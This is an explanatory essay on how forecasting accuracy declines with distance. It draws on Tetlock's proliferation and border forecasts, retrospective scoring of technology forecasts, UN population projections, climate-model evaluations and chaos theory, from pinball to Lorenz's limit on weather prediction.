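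We can learn little about the size of the risk from a quarter-century without a nuclear attack. If the true yearly chance had been 1%, the world would still have had a 78% chance of avoiding an attack for 25 years. The experts may have judged the danger better than the generalists did, or they may have underrated it and been lucky. Tetlock and colleagues concede that nobody can know whether the yearly risk was 5% or a billion times smaller.

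### What the critics said

Tetlock and colleagues describe the wider dispute as one between "radical skeptics", who hold that forecasting politics decades ahead is futile, and "moderate meliorists", who expect it to work on some subjects. The sceptics can object that the study asked easy questions about a calm period. Tetlock and colleagues accept that they chose subjects to give forecasters a realistic chance, but deny that the experts' lead came only from the easy cases. The lead remained when they counted only India, Pakistan and North Korea as hard cases, when they added Iran, and when they also added Iraq, Syria and Libya.

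The three commentators, all political scientists, were more interested in why expertise had helped on one subject and not the other. According to the reply by Tetlock and colleagues, Daniel Treisman proposed that experts have an advantage when the causes of an event are regular, but not so regular that everyone can see them. Building a bomb takes a known series of steps, whereas borders move for many unrelated reasons. Etel Solingen suggested that the generalists relied too much on the popular theory that any state with armed rivals and enough technology will eventually want its own bomb. The forecasts fit her account fairly well. The theory points to eight countries that did not acquire nuclear weapons, and the generalists gave six of them higher probabilities than the experts did. The two groups gave similar probabilities for the other two, Germany and Iran.

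Poast, in *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes*, adds that people who only follow the news tend to underestimate how hard it is to build a nuclear weapon. Border disputes demand less technical knowledge, so a specialist has less to add. Poast is also impressed that the forecasters were on the right side of 50% about 90% of the time or more. This is less impressive given that answering "nothing will change" to every question would have been right 92% of the time on proliferation and 85% on borders, compared with 96% and 90% for the experts.

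Poast mainly objects to testing bare probabilities, because a good theory predicts what will happen under certain conditions. His example is the political scientist John Mearsheimer's 1990 prediction that Europe would return to major war. Mearsheimer had assumed that NATO would dissolve, but it expanded instead. Many people count the forecast as a failure, while Poast calls it "actually quite accurate". It would be fairer to call it untested, since its condition was never met. Conditional forecasts are more useful to governments, as Tetlock and colleagues agree in their reply, but they are harder to learn from because researchers can score only those whose conditions are met.

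The reply acknowledges that the result depends heavily on the choice of questions. Expertise would have made almost no difference if every question had been as hard as the one about Iran, and everyone would have scored almost perfectly if every question had been as easy as whether Norway would build a bomb. Tetlock and colleagues want sceptics and meliorists to design the next study together and state their predictions in advance. For forecasts beyond five years, a sceptic might predict that expertise will have a standardised effect size of zero, with a standard deviation of 0.1, while a meliorist might predict 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.15. The proliferation experts' lead of 0.4 would be four standard deviations above the sceptic's prediction and a little over one above the meliorist's.

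### Fifty and a hundred years

To project the results further, Tetlock and colleagues fitted a curve to each group's scores:

Brier score after t years = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/α)^(−β))

The score starts at zero, on the assumption that forecasters know the present, and rises towards 1. The number α is the distance into the future at which the score reaches 0.5, and β controls the shape of the rise. On this projection, proliferation experts forecasting a century ahead still do much better than a coin flip, which scores 0.25. Non-experts also beat it, by a smaller margin. On borders, both groups' scores reach 0.25 just after 50 years.

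The projection rests on scores at only three distances, and many other curves would fit them about as well. It is also odd that this curve rises toward 1, the score of someone who is always certain and always wrong. A forecaster who knew she couldn't see that far ahead would state the base rate, and if she had it right, her expected score would be no worse than 0.25.

Beating a coin flip takes little skill when events are rare. Suppose countries on the nuclear list continued to declare weapons at the same pace, 12% every 25 years. About 22% would do so within 50 years, so someone who knew nothing about the subject and always said "nothing will change" would score 0.22 and beat the coin. Forecasting the base rate would score 0.17 at 50 years and 0.24 at 100. The proliferation experts would still do better if the curve is right, since a version drawn through their scores at 5 and 25 years gives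 about 0.07 at 50 years and 0.11 at 100. But at the observed pace, about 40% of the borders in question would change within 50 years, and the base rate would score 0.24, so border forecasters whose scores reach 0.25 shortly after 50 years would have no skill left by then.

Some of the forecasts extend that far. In 1997 the experts put the chance of nuclear use in combat at 29% within 50 years and 40% within a century, and the non-experts put it at 30% and 42%. Because the two groups gave almost the same long-range forecasts, the experts' better record doesn't help anyone choose between them.

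The experts and non-experts reached this agreement in different ways. The experts' ten-year figure was 5%, and a 5% risk per decade compounds to 40% over a century, exactly the figure they gave. The non-experts' ten-year figure of 13% would compound to 75%, far above their answer. (Averages across people who disagree should rise more slowly than this, but probably not by enough to close such a gap.) On proliferation and borders, too, most people who saw some risk in the first five years raised their later forecasts by less than compounding requires, though proliferation experts came closest to the correct increase. Tetlock and colleagues point out that this error can hide another, because someone who starts too high and then hardly raises her forecast may end up near the right figure by accident.

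### Why older forecasts teach little

Scoring old long-range forecasts could be quicker than waiting another 25 years to test new ones. Muehlhauser tried this for Open Philanthropy and concluded in 2019 that the old exercises offer little of value.

Many of the forecasts are too vague to score. One from 1964 was that "general immunization against bacterial and viral diseases" would be available by 2000. This could have meant one vaccine against everything, one vaccine against several diseases, or wide use of many separate vaccines. Another from the same year was for "reliable" weather forecasts between 1972 and 1988, with no standard for how accurate they had to be. In 1983 someone predicted that large corporate farms run for absentee owners would not make up a "significant number" of farms by 2000. But a 1972 forecast that the air would contain 380 parts per million of carbon dioxide by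 2000 is unambiguous.

Even precise forecasts can be hard to check. In 1980 someone predicted that 400 cities would have more than a million people in 2000. The researchers Muehlhauser commissioned found population figures for other years but not for 2000 itself, and the count also depends on how city boundaries are defined. For a 1967 forecast of the number of Americans aged 14 and over, they found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted only people aged 15 and over.

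Even where the outcome is clear, the old forecasters rarely gave probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration. There is also usually no baseline for judging how hard the questions were. Muehlhauser suggests comparing old forecasts with a simple extension of past trends, or with a poll of educated people from the same period, but the data for this seldom exist.

The forecasters also had little reason to try hard. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with even the best-known exercises ever went back to check them. A more recent tournament suggests that this lack of checking matters. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) asked specialists and superforecasters how likely various threats to humanity were in the near and distant future. The two groups discussed the questions for four months, with incentives to share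 their best arguments, but neither changed the other's mind much. Those most worried about artificial intelligence gave especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. Karger and colleagues think people look for evidence that confirms their views when they are unlikely to be proved wrong soon. Part of the pattern may have a simpler explanation, since someone who expects AI to become dangerous only after several decades would naturally give extreme forecasts only for the long run.

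Muehlhauser also doubts how much a good record would show. Few of the exercises assigned people to forecasting methods at random, so a method may have succeeded because it attracted better forecasters or easier questions. Success with one type of forecast may also not carry over to another, such as his colleagues' forecasts about their grants, which are often vague, hastily written and without an obvious base rate.

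### Scoring old technology forecasts

Several researchers have scored old forecasts, mostly about technology. The success rates they found range from 14% to 76%, and much of the difference comes from what each study counted as a success.

The best-known collection is a 1967 list of 100 innovations that the American futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener called "very likely" to appear by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, reports that a panel of technologists judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely, but about 80% of those in computers and communications. Albright suggests that steady trends in the cost and power of those technologies were already visible in 1967. A smaller exercise from 1981 predicted whether 18 developments in mental health care would happen over the next 30 years. Of those predictions,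 13 proved right, a score that coin flips would match or beat about one time in twenty.

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested nine characteristics of forecasts and found that only the method and the distance into the future had a statistically significant effect on success. About 38% of forecasts for the next ten years succeeded, but only 14% of those for eleven years or more. The success rate fell even though longer-range forecasts were allowed larger errors. The event had to happen within 30% of the forecast's time span from the predicted year, so a forecast made in 1980 for 1985 could be off by a year and a half, and one for 2000 by six years.

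These figures measure timing more than foresight. A forecaster who correctly predicted a technology but expected it ten years too early would still be marked wrong. Fye and colleagues found that expert judgment produced the most forecasts that eventually came true, but quantitative methods were better at predicting when. Forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late, contrary to the common belief that technologists are always too optimistic.

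Muehlhauser commissioned a follow-up on long-range forecasts from one of the same researchers. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, set out to check at least 400 of them. It treated every forecast as a claim that something would first happen in about a certain year. That works for a forecast of the first Moon landing but not for a forecast of the level of employment in a given year, because employment can reach the predicted level early and then move away from it. Muehlhauser advises against drawing major conclusions from the results, but he thinks other researchers could use the collection of forecasts.

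Kott and Perconti (2018) report the most favourable result, in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. They took 81 forecasts about land warfare in 2020 from five sets of publications, mostly from the 1990s and including a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists judged whether each technology existed, giving partial credit for near misses. The average score was 0.76. Forecasts about sensors, communications and computing averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65, a difference similar to the one Albright reports.

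Kott and Perconti compare their 0.76 with the 14% that Fye and colleagues found, but the two numbers measure different things. Kott and Perconti counted a technology if it existed anywhere in the world by 2020, however early it had appeared, and even if it was only a tested prototype that no army had bought. They also removed the forecasts' original caveats, changing "possible, if research goes well" to "will be available", so we can't tell whether the forecasters were suitably confident. Some of the forecasts nearly contradict each other: one was that aircraft would carry lasers able to shoot down other aircraft, and another was that no laser weapons would be available on aircraft or ground vehicles. Others came from a project by the Army's own officers and may partly describe what the Army already intended to develop.

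Kott and Perconti consider a different limitation more serious. They counted predicted technologies that failed to appear, but not technologies that appeared and that no one had predicted. A forecaster who listed three obvious improvements to existing weapons would get a perfect score even if she missed every important invention of the next 25 years.

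## Why does accuracy fall quickly for some things and slowly for others?

Experts in Tetlock's studies forecast nuclear proliferation 25 years ahead more skilfully than elections, growth and inflation one or two years ahead. This is partly because some features of the present leave traces for decades, while others fade within months. Information theory, the mathematics of communication, can be used to measure how long these traces last.

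### Measuring information about the future

The usual unit of information is the bit. One bit is the uncertainty about a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely. If the chance of yes is p, the uncertainty in bits, or entropy, is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

This equals 1 at 50%, 0.47 at 90% and zero when the answer is certain.

Suppose that two parties each govern a country half the time, and that there is a 10% chance each year that power changes hands. A forecaster who doesn't know which party is in power has one bit of uncertainty about who will govern next year. Learning which party it is lets them give that party a 90% chance, which reduces their uncertainty by 0.53 bits, to 0.47. The chance that the same party will be in power h years from now is ½ + ½ × 0.8^h, so the amount by which it exceeds 50% shrinks by a fifth every year.

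| Forecast horizon | Chance that today's governing party is in power | Information from knowing the present | Best possible Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 90% | 0.53 bits | 0.09 |
| 5 years | 66% | 0.08 bits | 0.22 |
| 10 years | 55% | 0.008 bits | 0.247 |
| 25 years | 50.2% | 0.00001 bits | 0.25 |

Catt defines the "forecastability" of an outcome at a given horizon as the amount in the third column, and its values across all horizons as the forecastability profile. The profile sets a floor under every method's error. The floor is exact for the logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

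expected log score = uncertainty left by the information + penalty for misusing the information

A better method can shrink only the second term. In the example, even a perfect forecaster looking ten years ahead would beat a coin flip by only 0.008 bits on average. The floor is less exact for the Brier score. A standard inequality that Catt cites implies that a forecaster can improve on the base rate's Brier score by at most about 0.35 times the number of bits.

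If each year's state of a system depends only on the previous year's state and on chance, its present state gives no more information about a distant year than about a nearer one. Today's state affects the tenth year only through the ninth, and chance can remove information about today's state along the way but cannot restore it. Mathematicians call this the data-processing inequality.

In Catt's example of a series with a yearly cycle, the current month was a better guide to the same month next year than to the month halfway between. This is consistent with the rule because the calculation used only the current month's value. Someone with the full history who forecasts December's sales in June can use everything that was available the previous December, plus six more months of data. So if the pattern is stable, her best forecast six months ahead is at least as good as her best forecast twelve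 months ahead.

How accuracy changes with distance also depends on what the forecaster knows. In another of Catt's examples, an outside indicator makes a series predictable six to eight months ahead, where the series' own history had helped little. Catt (2026), in *On the Limits of Prediction*, suggests that forecasters choose the smallest improvement worth the effort and work only on the horizons where the available information could improve the forecast by more than that.

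Some evidence suggests that the measure works. Catt reports a test on more than 42,000 series that compared the information estimated from past data with the error of later forecasts. In five of six groups, series with more information tended to have smaller errors, with correlations between −0.41 and −0.72. But Catt recommends at least 200 observations per series, and nobody has 200 comparable years of data on coups or border changes. For long horizons, researchers usually have to assume a simple process and estimate its few parameters.

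### Variables that return to their average

Many economic variables fluctuate around a long-run average. In the simplest model, a fixed share ρ (rho) of this year's gap from the average survives into next year, and a random shock is added. After h years, only ρ^h of today's gap remains. The share of the variance in outcomes that a forecaster can predict is the square of that:

predictable share = ρ^(2h)

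The predictable share is also the best possible skill, measured by squared error against a forecaster who always predicts the long-run average. Doubling the forecast distance squares this share, so small differences in persistence have large effects. With ρ = 0.9, the share is 81% at one year, 12% at ten years and 0.5% at 25 years, but with ρ = 0.99 it is 60% at 25 years.

*An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Lunsford and West, 2024) estimates persistence for ten variables in up to 18 countries, mostly rich ones, with records going back about 150 years. The table applies the formula to the paper's median estimates for five of the variables.

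| Variable | Yearly persistence | Predictable share at 1 year | At 10 years | At 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in GDP per person | 0.24 | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Inflation | 0.62 | 38% | under 0.1% | 0% |
| Population growth | 0.81 | 66% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Short-term interest rates | 0.90 | 81% | 12% | 0.5% |
| Investment as a share of GDP | 0.96 | 92% | 44% | 13% |

The table probably understates how far ahead some of these variables can be predicted. Lunsford and West found signs that shocks to inflation and population growth fade more slowly than by a constant percentage each year.

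They then tested forecasting models on the historical data. They gave each model at least 48 years of data to forecast a variable's average over the next 10, 25 and 50 years, then moved the starting point forward a year and repeated the test. For the variables that most clearly return to an average, such as growth and inflation, a model like the one above was about as accurate at all three distances as simply projecting the past average. Knowing whether the economy is booming or in recession therefore hardly helps to predict its average growth over the next decade.

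The model did help to show how uncertain the forecasts were. Lunsford and West gave each forecast as a range that should contain the outcome 68% of the time. Ranges calculated as if every year were independent were too narrow, containing only 50% of outcomes at ten years and 42% at 25 years. The table shows how the better models did. "Drifting variables" are those with little or no tendency to return to an average, such as interest rates. For these, the model projected the latest value.

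| | 10 years | 25 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variables that return to an average: typical share of outcomes inside the 68% range | 70% | 66% | 54% |
| Middle half of results | 61–80% | 53–78% | 28–80% |
| Drifting variables: typical share of outcomes inside the 68% range | 70% | 72% | 78% |
| Middle half of results | 58–77% | 39–84% | 44–89% |

Lunsford and West concluded in 2024 that forecasts can be reasonably well calibrated up to 25 years ahead but not 50, and they reaffirmed the result for 10 and 25 years in the published version (2026). Their 136 data series provide limited evidence about 25-year forecasts, because each series contains at most four non-overlapping 25-year periods and the countries went through the same world wars and depressions. They also identified the best of six models after seeing the results, whereas a forecaster in 1920 would have had to choose in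 advance.

These forecasts are also easier than forecasts for a single distant year, because good and bad years partly cancel out in an average. If years were independent, a 25-year average would vary a fifth as much as a single year.

### Trends with random steps

Other variables never return to a fixed level. The price of a technology may fall by about 10% a year, but if it falls by 20% one year, the next year's fall usually starts from the new, lower price. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, model the logarithm of a technology's cost as a steady trend plus a random step each year. If K is the typical size of a step, and the forecaster estimates the trend from the last m yearly changes, the variance of her error after h years is

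K² × (h + h²/m)

The first term comes from the random steps. Because they are independent, their variances add up, so the typical error grows with the square root of h. The second term comes from error in the estimated trend. A trend that is wrong by 1% a year leads to an error of about 25% after 25 years, so this part of the typical error grows in proportion to h and its variance in proportion to h². (A further correction is needed because K also has to be estimated.)

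The second term is larger than the first when the forecast extends further into the future than the data extend into the past. With five years of data, the error variance ten years ahead is 30K², of which 20K² comes from error in estimating the trend. With 33 years of data, the variance is 13K², of which 3K² comes from error in estimating the trend.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies, including transistors, chemicals, wind turbines and beer. At each past date, they estimated the trend from the previous five yearly changes and forecast up to 20 years ahead, making 6,391 forecasts in all. The errors grew with distance much as the formula implies, but had about twice the variance. Allowing for shocks that partly carry over into the following year removed most of the difference.

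They then used the method to forecast the price of solar modules, which was $0.82 per watt in 2013 and had been falling by about 10% a year. The table uses their formula and estimates, including the allowance for shocks that carry over.

| Forecast horizon, from 2013 | Central forecast, per watt | 68% range | Chance that the price is lower than in 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $0.74 | $0.64–0.86 | 74% |
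| 5 years | $0.50 | $0.31–0.80 | 86% |
| 10 years | $0.30 | $0.15–0.62 | 92% |
| 17 years | $0.15 | $0.05–0.42 | 95% |

When a price is expected to keep falling, its exact level becomes harder to predict further ahead, but it becomes easier to predict that the price will be lower than it is today. After one year, a random increase can easily outweigh an expected 10% fall. After 17 years, the expected fall is so large that only a long run of random increases, or a badly wrong estimate of the trend, could cancel it.

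The test was somewhat easier than real forecasting would be. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the full record, including nuclear power, whose costs had risen. A forecaster in the past could not have known which technologies to drop. There are also signs that progress was slightly slower than the method predicted beyond about eleven years, though few of the records are long enough to test this.

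Adding information about production seems to help only a little. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), a method that ties falling costs to the total amount produced was only slightly more accurate than this method. When one made a large error, the other usually made a similar error in the same direction, which suggests that the same surprises caused both errors.

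For interest rates and other variables that drift without a clear trend, the latest value is more useful than the past average, but its advantage shrinks as forecasts reach further ahead. Lunsford and West scored each forecast range with a penalty for its width and another if the outcome fell outside it. For forecasts ten years ahead, ranges built around the latest value typically had a total penalty 48% lower than ranges built around the past average. The difference was 17% at 25 years and 9% at 50. These figures overstate the latest value's advantage, because the ranges built around the past average were far too narrow.

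### Well calibrated but too wide to use

A forecaster can stay calibrated at any distance by making her ranges wide enough. For example, the 68% range for the price of solar modules in 2030 runs from 5 to 42 cents. A company deciding whether to build a factory might find that range nearly useless, even if ranges made this way contain the outcome 68% of the time.

NBER's *Evaluating Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* (2022), a summary of an earlier version of Lunsford and West's study, gives examples for the United States. The ranges are for yearly averages over 2021–45, and the last column shows what they would add up to over the 25 years.

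| Variable | 68% range for the yearly average | Total change over 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in GDP per person | 0.7% to 2.3% | Incomes rise by 19% to 77% |
| Inflation | −0.4% to 5.1% | Prices fall by 10% or rise about 3.5-fold |
| Long-term interest rates | −1.7% to 3.7% | |

The growth forecast is useful for some purposes because it excludes stagnation and very rapid growth. But a pension system that could easily afford its promises at the top of the range might be in serious trouble at the bottom. The inflation forecast is almost useless for estimating what a fixed pension will buy in 2045. Outcomes should fall outside even these ranges about a third of the time.

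The US Social Security Administration, which runs the public pension system, publishes much narrower ranges for some of the same variables. Its low and high scenarios were 1.8% and 3% for inflation, and 3.3% and 5.1% for long-term interest rates. Its central projection for interest rates, 4.1%, was above the top of the model's range. The agency does not state probabilities for these scenarios. A narrow range makes planning easier, but it is only better if the forecaster has information that justifies it.

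### Patterns that hold until they break

Some things hardly change for decades and then change suddenly. A border may stay exactly where it is for a century and then move in a week. If the chance of a break is the same every year, the chance that the pattern still holds after h years is

exp(−λh)

where λ (lambda) is the yearly rate of breaks. This is the same compounding as for the yearly risk of war, written for a risk that runs continuously.

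| Yearly rate of breaks | Still holds after 10 years | After 25 years | After 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 98% | 95% | 90% |
| 1% | 90% | 78% | 61% | 37% |
| 5% | 61% | 29% | 8% | 1% |

In Tetlock's study, 9 of the 40 border questions resolved yes within 25 years, or about 1% a year. The questions were weighted towards places where change seemed possible, so the rate for ordinary borders is probably much lower.

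Errors in forecasts of prices or growth rates grow gradually, but a forecaster who says that a pattern will not change is exactly right until it breaks and may then be completely wrong. A long run of successes therefore gives little warning. If a pattern has held for 50 years, a forecaster can rule out with 95% confidence only an annual chance of a break above about 6%. At 6%, the pattern would have a 22% chance of lasting another 25 years. To narrow the range, a forecaster needs either a much longer record or many similar cases.

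Some patterns have held for a century or more. Farmer and Lafond note that the inflation-adjusted price of coal has stayed within a factor of about three over 150 years, with no long-term trend. In related work on more than a hundred minerals, they found that every price changed by less than a factor of ten over a century. A forecaster in 1900 who predicted that this pattern would continue would have been right, but could not have said whether coal would be cheap or expensive in a particular year.

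Trends can also break. Farmer and Lafond's data include several technologies whose cost trends changed, and the errors they measured include the effects of these breaks. They conclude that breaks were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless over 20 years, but this evidence covers only technologies like those in their sample. Catt warns that after a break, a profile estimated from earlier data may no longer apply, and that forecasters may need a lot of new data to estimate a new one.

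### Population forecasts and people already born

The United Nations' population projections are among the most successful long-range forecasts of human affairs. In 1958 the UN projected that the world would have 6.28 billion people in 2000. According to the National Research Council's *Beyond Six Billion* (2000), the actual figure was about 6.06 billion, so the error was 3.6% after some 40 years. A forecast of no growth from the 1958 total of about 2.9 billion would have been too low by about half.

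UN projections of the world population in 2000 were off by 2.8% on average. The worst, made in 1968, was 7% too high. Our World in Data's *The UN has made population projections for more than 50 years* (2023) finds that most projections since 1968 were within 1 to 2% of the latest estimates, and none was off by more than 5%. The figures for the worst case probably differ partly because demographers have since revised their estimates of past populations.

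Errors for individual countries were much larger. They averaged 4.8% at five years, rose by about 2.5 percentage points for every further five years, and reached 17% at 30. The average error was thus about 3.5 times as large at 30 years as at five. Independent random steps alone would have made it about 2.4 times as large, and a wrong growth rate alone would have made it six times as large. The actual increase lies between the two, as we would expect if growth varies randomly around a trend and the forecaster has to estimate the trend's growth rate. This comparison is rough because part of the error was there from the start.

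The projections started from estimates of each country's current population that were off by about 3% on average, usually because the latest census was old or unreliable. This error explained at least 60% of the variation in bias across countries five years ahead, but only about 10% 30 years ahead. Better data about the present would therefore have improved short-range projections a great deal and long-range ones only slightly.

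Population forecasts lose accuracy slowly mainly because most people who will be alive in 20 or 30 years have already been born. In 15-year projections for Europe and North America, the UN overestimated the number of children under five by 12% and underestimated the number of people aged 80 and over by 12%. For people aged 15 to 64, errors in major world regions did not exceed 2%. The accurate range began at age 20 in 20-year projections and at 25 in 25-year projections. In each case, the forecasts were good for people who were already alive at the start and had not yet reached old age.

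Migration is much less predictable. The projections got its direction right only 60% of the time, and they missed sudden changes, such as workers moving to oil-rich states and refugees fleeing wars. In the Middle East and North Africa, 25-year projections were off by almost 25% on average. The world's population is easier to forecast than almost any single country's, because migration cannot change it and errors for different countries partly cancel out.

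This advantage runs out within about a lifetime. The World Bank estimated in 1998 that half of the people then alive would still be alive in 2050, but that they would make up only a third of the population. Forecasts for 2100 depend mostly on the number of children that people not yet born will have, and these forecasts have changed quickly. In 2019 the UN expected 10.9 billion people in 2100 and continued growth. In 2022 it expected a peak of about 10.4 billion in the mid-2080s. United Nations (2024) expected a peak of 10.3 billion, followed by a decline to 10.2 billion in 2100. According to the Los Angeles Times' *World population is projected to grow from 8.2 billion to a peak* (2024), the UN had put the chance of a peak this century at about 30% a decade earlier.

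Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick have a model in which the world's population peaks at 9 billion in 2056, about three decades before the UN's date, according to *新研究*, a report by the Chinese news outlet 红星新闻 (2026). They argue that the world's birth rate may already be too low to replace each generation, and they find no country where the long-term decline has clearly ended. The UN's good record over 20 to 40 years does little to settle this dispute, because that accuracy came largely from counting people who were already alive when the forecasts were made.

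### Climate and the response to a known push

Climate scientists can project average temperatures decades ahead, although nobody can forecast the weather more than a few weeks ahead. Weather forecasts fail beyond that point because small errors in measuring today's atmosphere grow quickly. A climate projection does not depend on today's weather, because it estimates how the average will respond to a lasting influence, called a forcing, such as the heat trapped by additional carbon dioxide.

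*Evaluating the performance of past climate model projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compares models published between 1970 and 2007 with the warming that followed. A projection can fail because the modellers misjudged how much carbon dioxide and other pollutants people would emit, or because they misjudged how strongly the climate would respond. The paper therefore tests the models against observations twice, first on warming over time and then on warming per unit of forcing (the change in Earth's energy balance that drives warming). Most did well on the first test. The second test removes errors in projected forcing, and 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations on it.

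A single accurate projection can still be partly luck. RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, rates a 1972 projection by J. S. Sawyer as the most accurate of the early ones, but calls its success "somewhat fortuitous". The agreement among many later models is better evidence that the physics is right.

Steady warming makes some climate questions easier to answer for distant years than for near ones, much as falling costs do for questions about solar modules. Suppose that the world warms by 0.2°C per decade and that temperatures in individual years vary around this trend by about 0.1°C. The chance that a given year will be warmer than the present one is 56% for next year, 92% for ten years from now and over 99.9% for 25 years from now. Yearly variation also adds less uncertainty to long-range forecasts of temperature than to those of technology costs, because most of it soon passes.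 An unusually hot year does not permanently raise the starting point for later years, whereas a sudden fall in a technology's price usually lowers it permanently.

The second test resembles the conditional forecasts that Poast recommends, since it checks what the models predicted for a given amount of forcing. That is the fairest way to judge the physics, but it relies on knowledge of later emissions, which planners in 1980 did not have. A city deciding how high to build a sea wall for 2075 needs a forecast of the actual temperature, which also requires a forecast of energy use, technology and policy over the next half-century.

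## Does nature set limits that no forecaster could pass?

Scientists understand the physics of the atmosphere well, but nobody can predict the weather on a particular day two months from now. Such a forecast depends on measurements of today's atmosphere, which is chaotic, meaning that small errors in its starting state grow exponentially. Chaos limits even a forecaster who knows the physical laws exactly and reasons perfectly, because her measurements always contain some error.

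### How errors grow

If an error starts at size e and grows at a constant rate k, its size after a time t is e × exp(kt). The forecast remains useful until the error reaches the largest size the forecaster can tolerate, so

usable horizon = (1/k) × ln(tolerance ÷ e)

Because of the logarithm, each tenfold gain in measurement precision extends the forecast by the same amount of time, about 2.3/k. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz said in a 1972 talk that errors in forecasting large storm systems double about every three days (Palmer 2024, *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*). If the formula held for weather, each tenfold gain in precision would therefore add about ten days.

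Heninger (2023) works through a simplified game of pinball, in which a ball bounces without friction between three round disks. Each disk has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gap L between disks is 5 cm. Suppose two balls travel side by side, a tiny distance d apart. They hit the curved edge of a disk at slightly different points, where the surface faces in directions that differ by an angle of at least d/R. Bouncing doubles this angle, so by the time the balls have crossed the gap to the next disk, the distance between them is at least

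d × 2L/R

With these measurements, 2L/R is 5, so any error in the ball's position grows at least fivefold with every bounce. The table starts with an error of about the width of an atom.

| Bounces | Error in the ball's position |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0000001 mm |
| 4 | 0.00006 mm |
| 8 | 0.04 mm |
| 10 | 1 mm |
| 12 | 2.4 cm |

After 12 bounces the error is larger than a disk's radius, so the forecaster can't tell whether the ball will hit the next disk or miss it. If she had started with an error of a tenth of a millimetre, she would have reached that point after three or four bounces. Measuring a million times more precisely gives her only eight or nine more bounces.

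Heninger argues that quantum mechanics makes it impossible to place the ball more precisely than an atom's width. For something as heavy as a steel ball, the quantum limit is about ten million times smaller. The correction makes little difference, because that extra precision would let a forecaster predict only ten more bounces. Professional players mostly avoid the disks by catching the ball on a flipper and aiming it at ramps, where they can predict what it will do.

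Planetary orbits are also chaotic, but errors in predicting them grow very slowly. According to *Highly stable evolution of Earth's future orbit despite chaotic behavior* (2015), an error of 1 cm in a starting position takes 90 to 150 million years to grow to the distance between the Earth and the Sun. By the formula, each tenfold gain in precision extends the forecast by roughly 7 to 11 million years. Laskar (2012), in *Is the Solar System stable?*, puts the limit of accurate prediction at a few tens of millions of years.

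Better instruments cannot extend this limit very far. According to *On the Dynamical Stability of the Solar System* (2008), a starting error of about 10⁻⁴² metres would grow into a shift of 150 metres in the Earth's position after 500 million years. That starting error is millions of times smaller than the Planck length, the scale at which physicists expect their present theories to fail. For longer periods, astronomers run many simulations from slightly different starting positions and treat each result as equally possible. Laskar reports that in some simulations, planets collide or leave the solar system within five billion years.

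The same formula gives a limit of about a dozen bounces for pinball and tens of millions of years for planets. We know little about how far ahead anyone can predict a chaotic system unless we know how fast forecast errors grow.

### Lorenz's finite barrier

In pinball and planetary motion, measuring the starting state more precisely always lets a forecaster see further ahead, at least until quantum effects become important. Lorenz argued in 1969 that this may not be true of the weather. Palmer points out that this argument differs from Lorenz's better-known work of 1963, which used a model with only three equations. In that model, a forecaster can see as far ahead as she likes if she makes the starting error small enough. In the 1969 argument, the limit on foresight "cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error".

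The argument depends on weather having features of many sizes. A storm system contains clouds, and the clouds contain smaller eddies. Errors in the small features double faster than errors in the large ones, and they spread from eddies to clouds and from clouds to storms. A forecaster who starts measuring smaller features removes one source of error, but errors in still smaller features grow even faster, so each improvement extends her forecast by less than the one before.

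Palmer gives an example with round numbers. A weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes and ignores differences within each box. Suppose that it predicts storms seven days ahead, and that errors double twice as fast each time the features are half as wide. Halving the width of the boxes then adds 3.5 days. Halving it again adds 1.75 days, and so on. Even with infinitely small boxes, the total is

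7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 14 days

The theory of turbulence gives a more realistic ratio than one half. Palmer, in *Quantum Reality, Complex Numbers and the Meteorological Butterfly Effect*, assumes that errors take about as long to spread from one size of eddy to the next as the larger eddy takes to turn over. Air moves more slowly in small eddies, but it also has less far to go, and the turnover time works out as proportional to the eddy's size to the power of two thirds. An eddy half as wide therefore turns over in 0.63 times as long, and the times add up to

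1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + 0.63³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.63) = 2.7

times the first step. The next table applies this to a storm 1,000 km across, assuming that errors take five days to spread to it from features half its size.

| The forecaster measures everything perfectly down to | Time until errors reach the whole storm |
|---|---|
| 500 km | 5.0 days |
| 250 km | 8.1 days |
| 125 km | 10.1 days |
| 31 km | 12.2 days |
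| 1 km | 13.4 days |
| 1 m | 13.5 days |
| No limit | 13.5 days |

Measuring down to 1 m instead of 1 km is a thousandfold improvement but adds only about three hours to the forecast. Measuring everything smaller than a metre would add another two minutes. The five days are invented, so the table illustrates the argument and does not estimate limits for real storms. Lorenz's own calculation gave limits of about an hour for individual clouds, a few days for ordinary weather systems and a few weeks for the largest patterns.

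Valadão, Aurell and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence*, express the same result in terms of errors in wind speed. Within turbulence, an error ten times smaller grows at a hundred times the rate. The usable horizon is then proportional to

tolerance² − e²

If the forecaster's starting error is half the error she can tolerate, she reaches 75% of the longest possible horizon. If it is a tenth, she reaches 99%, and a perfect measurement could add only the last 1%.

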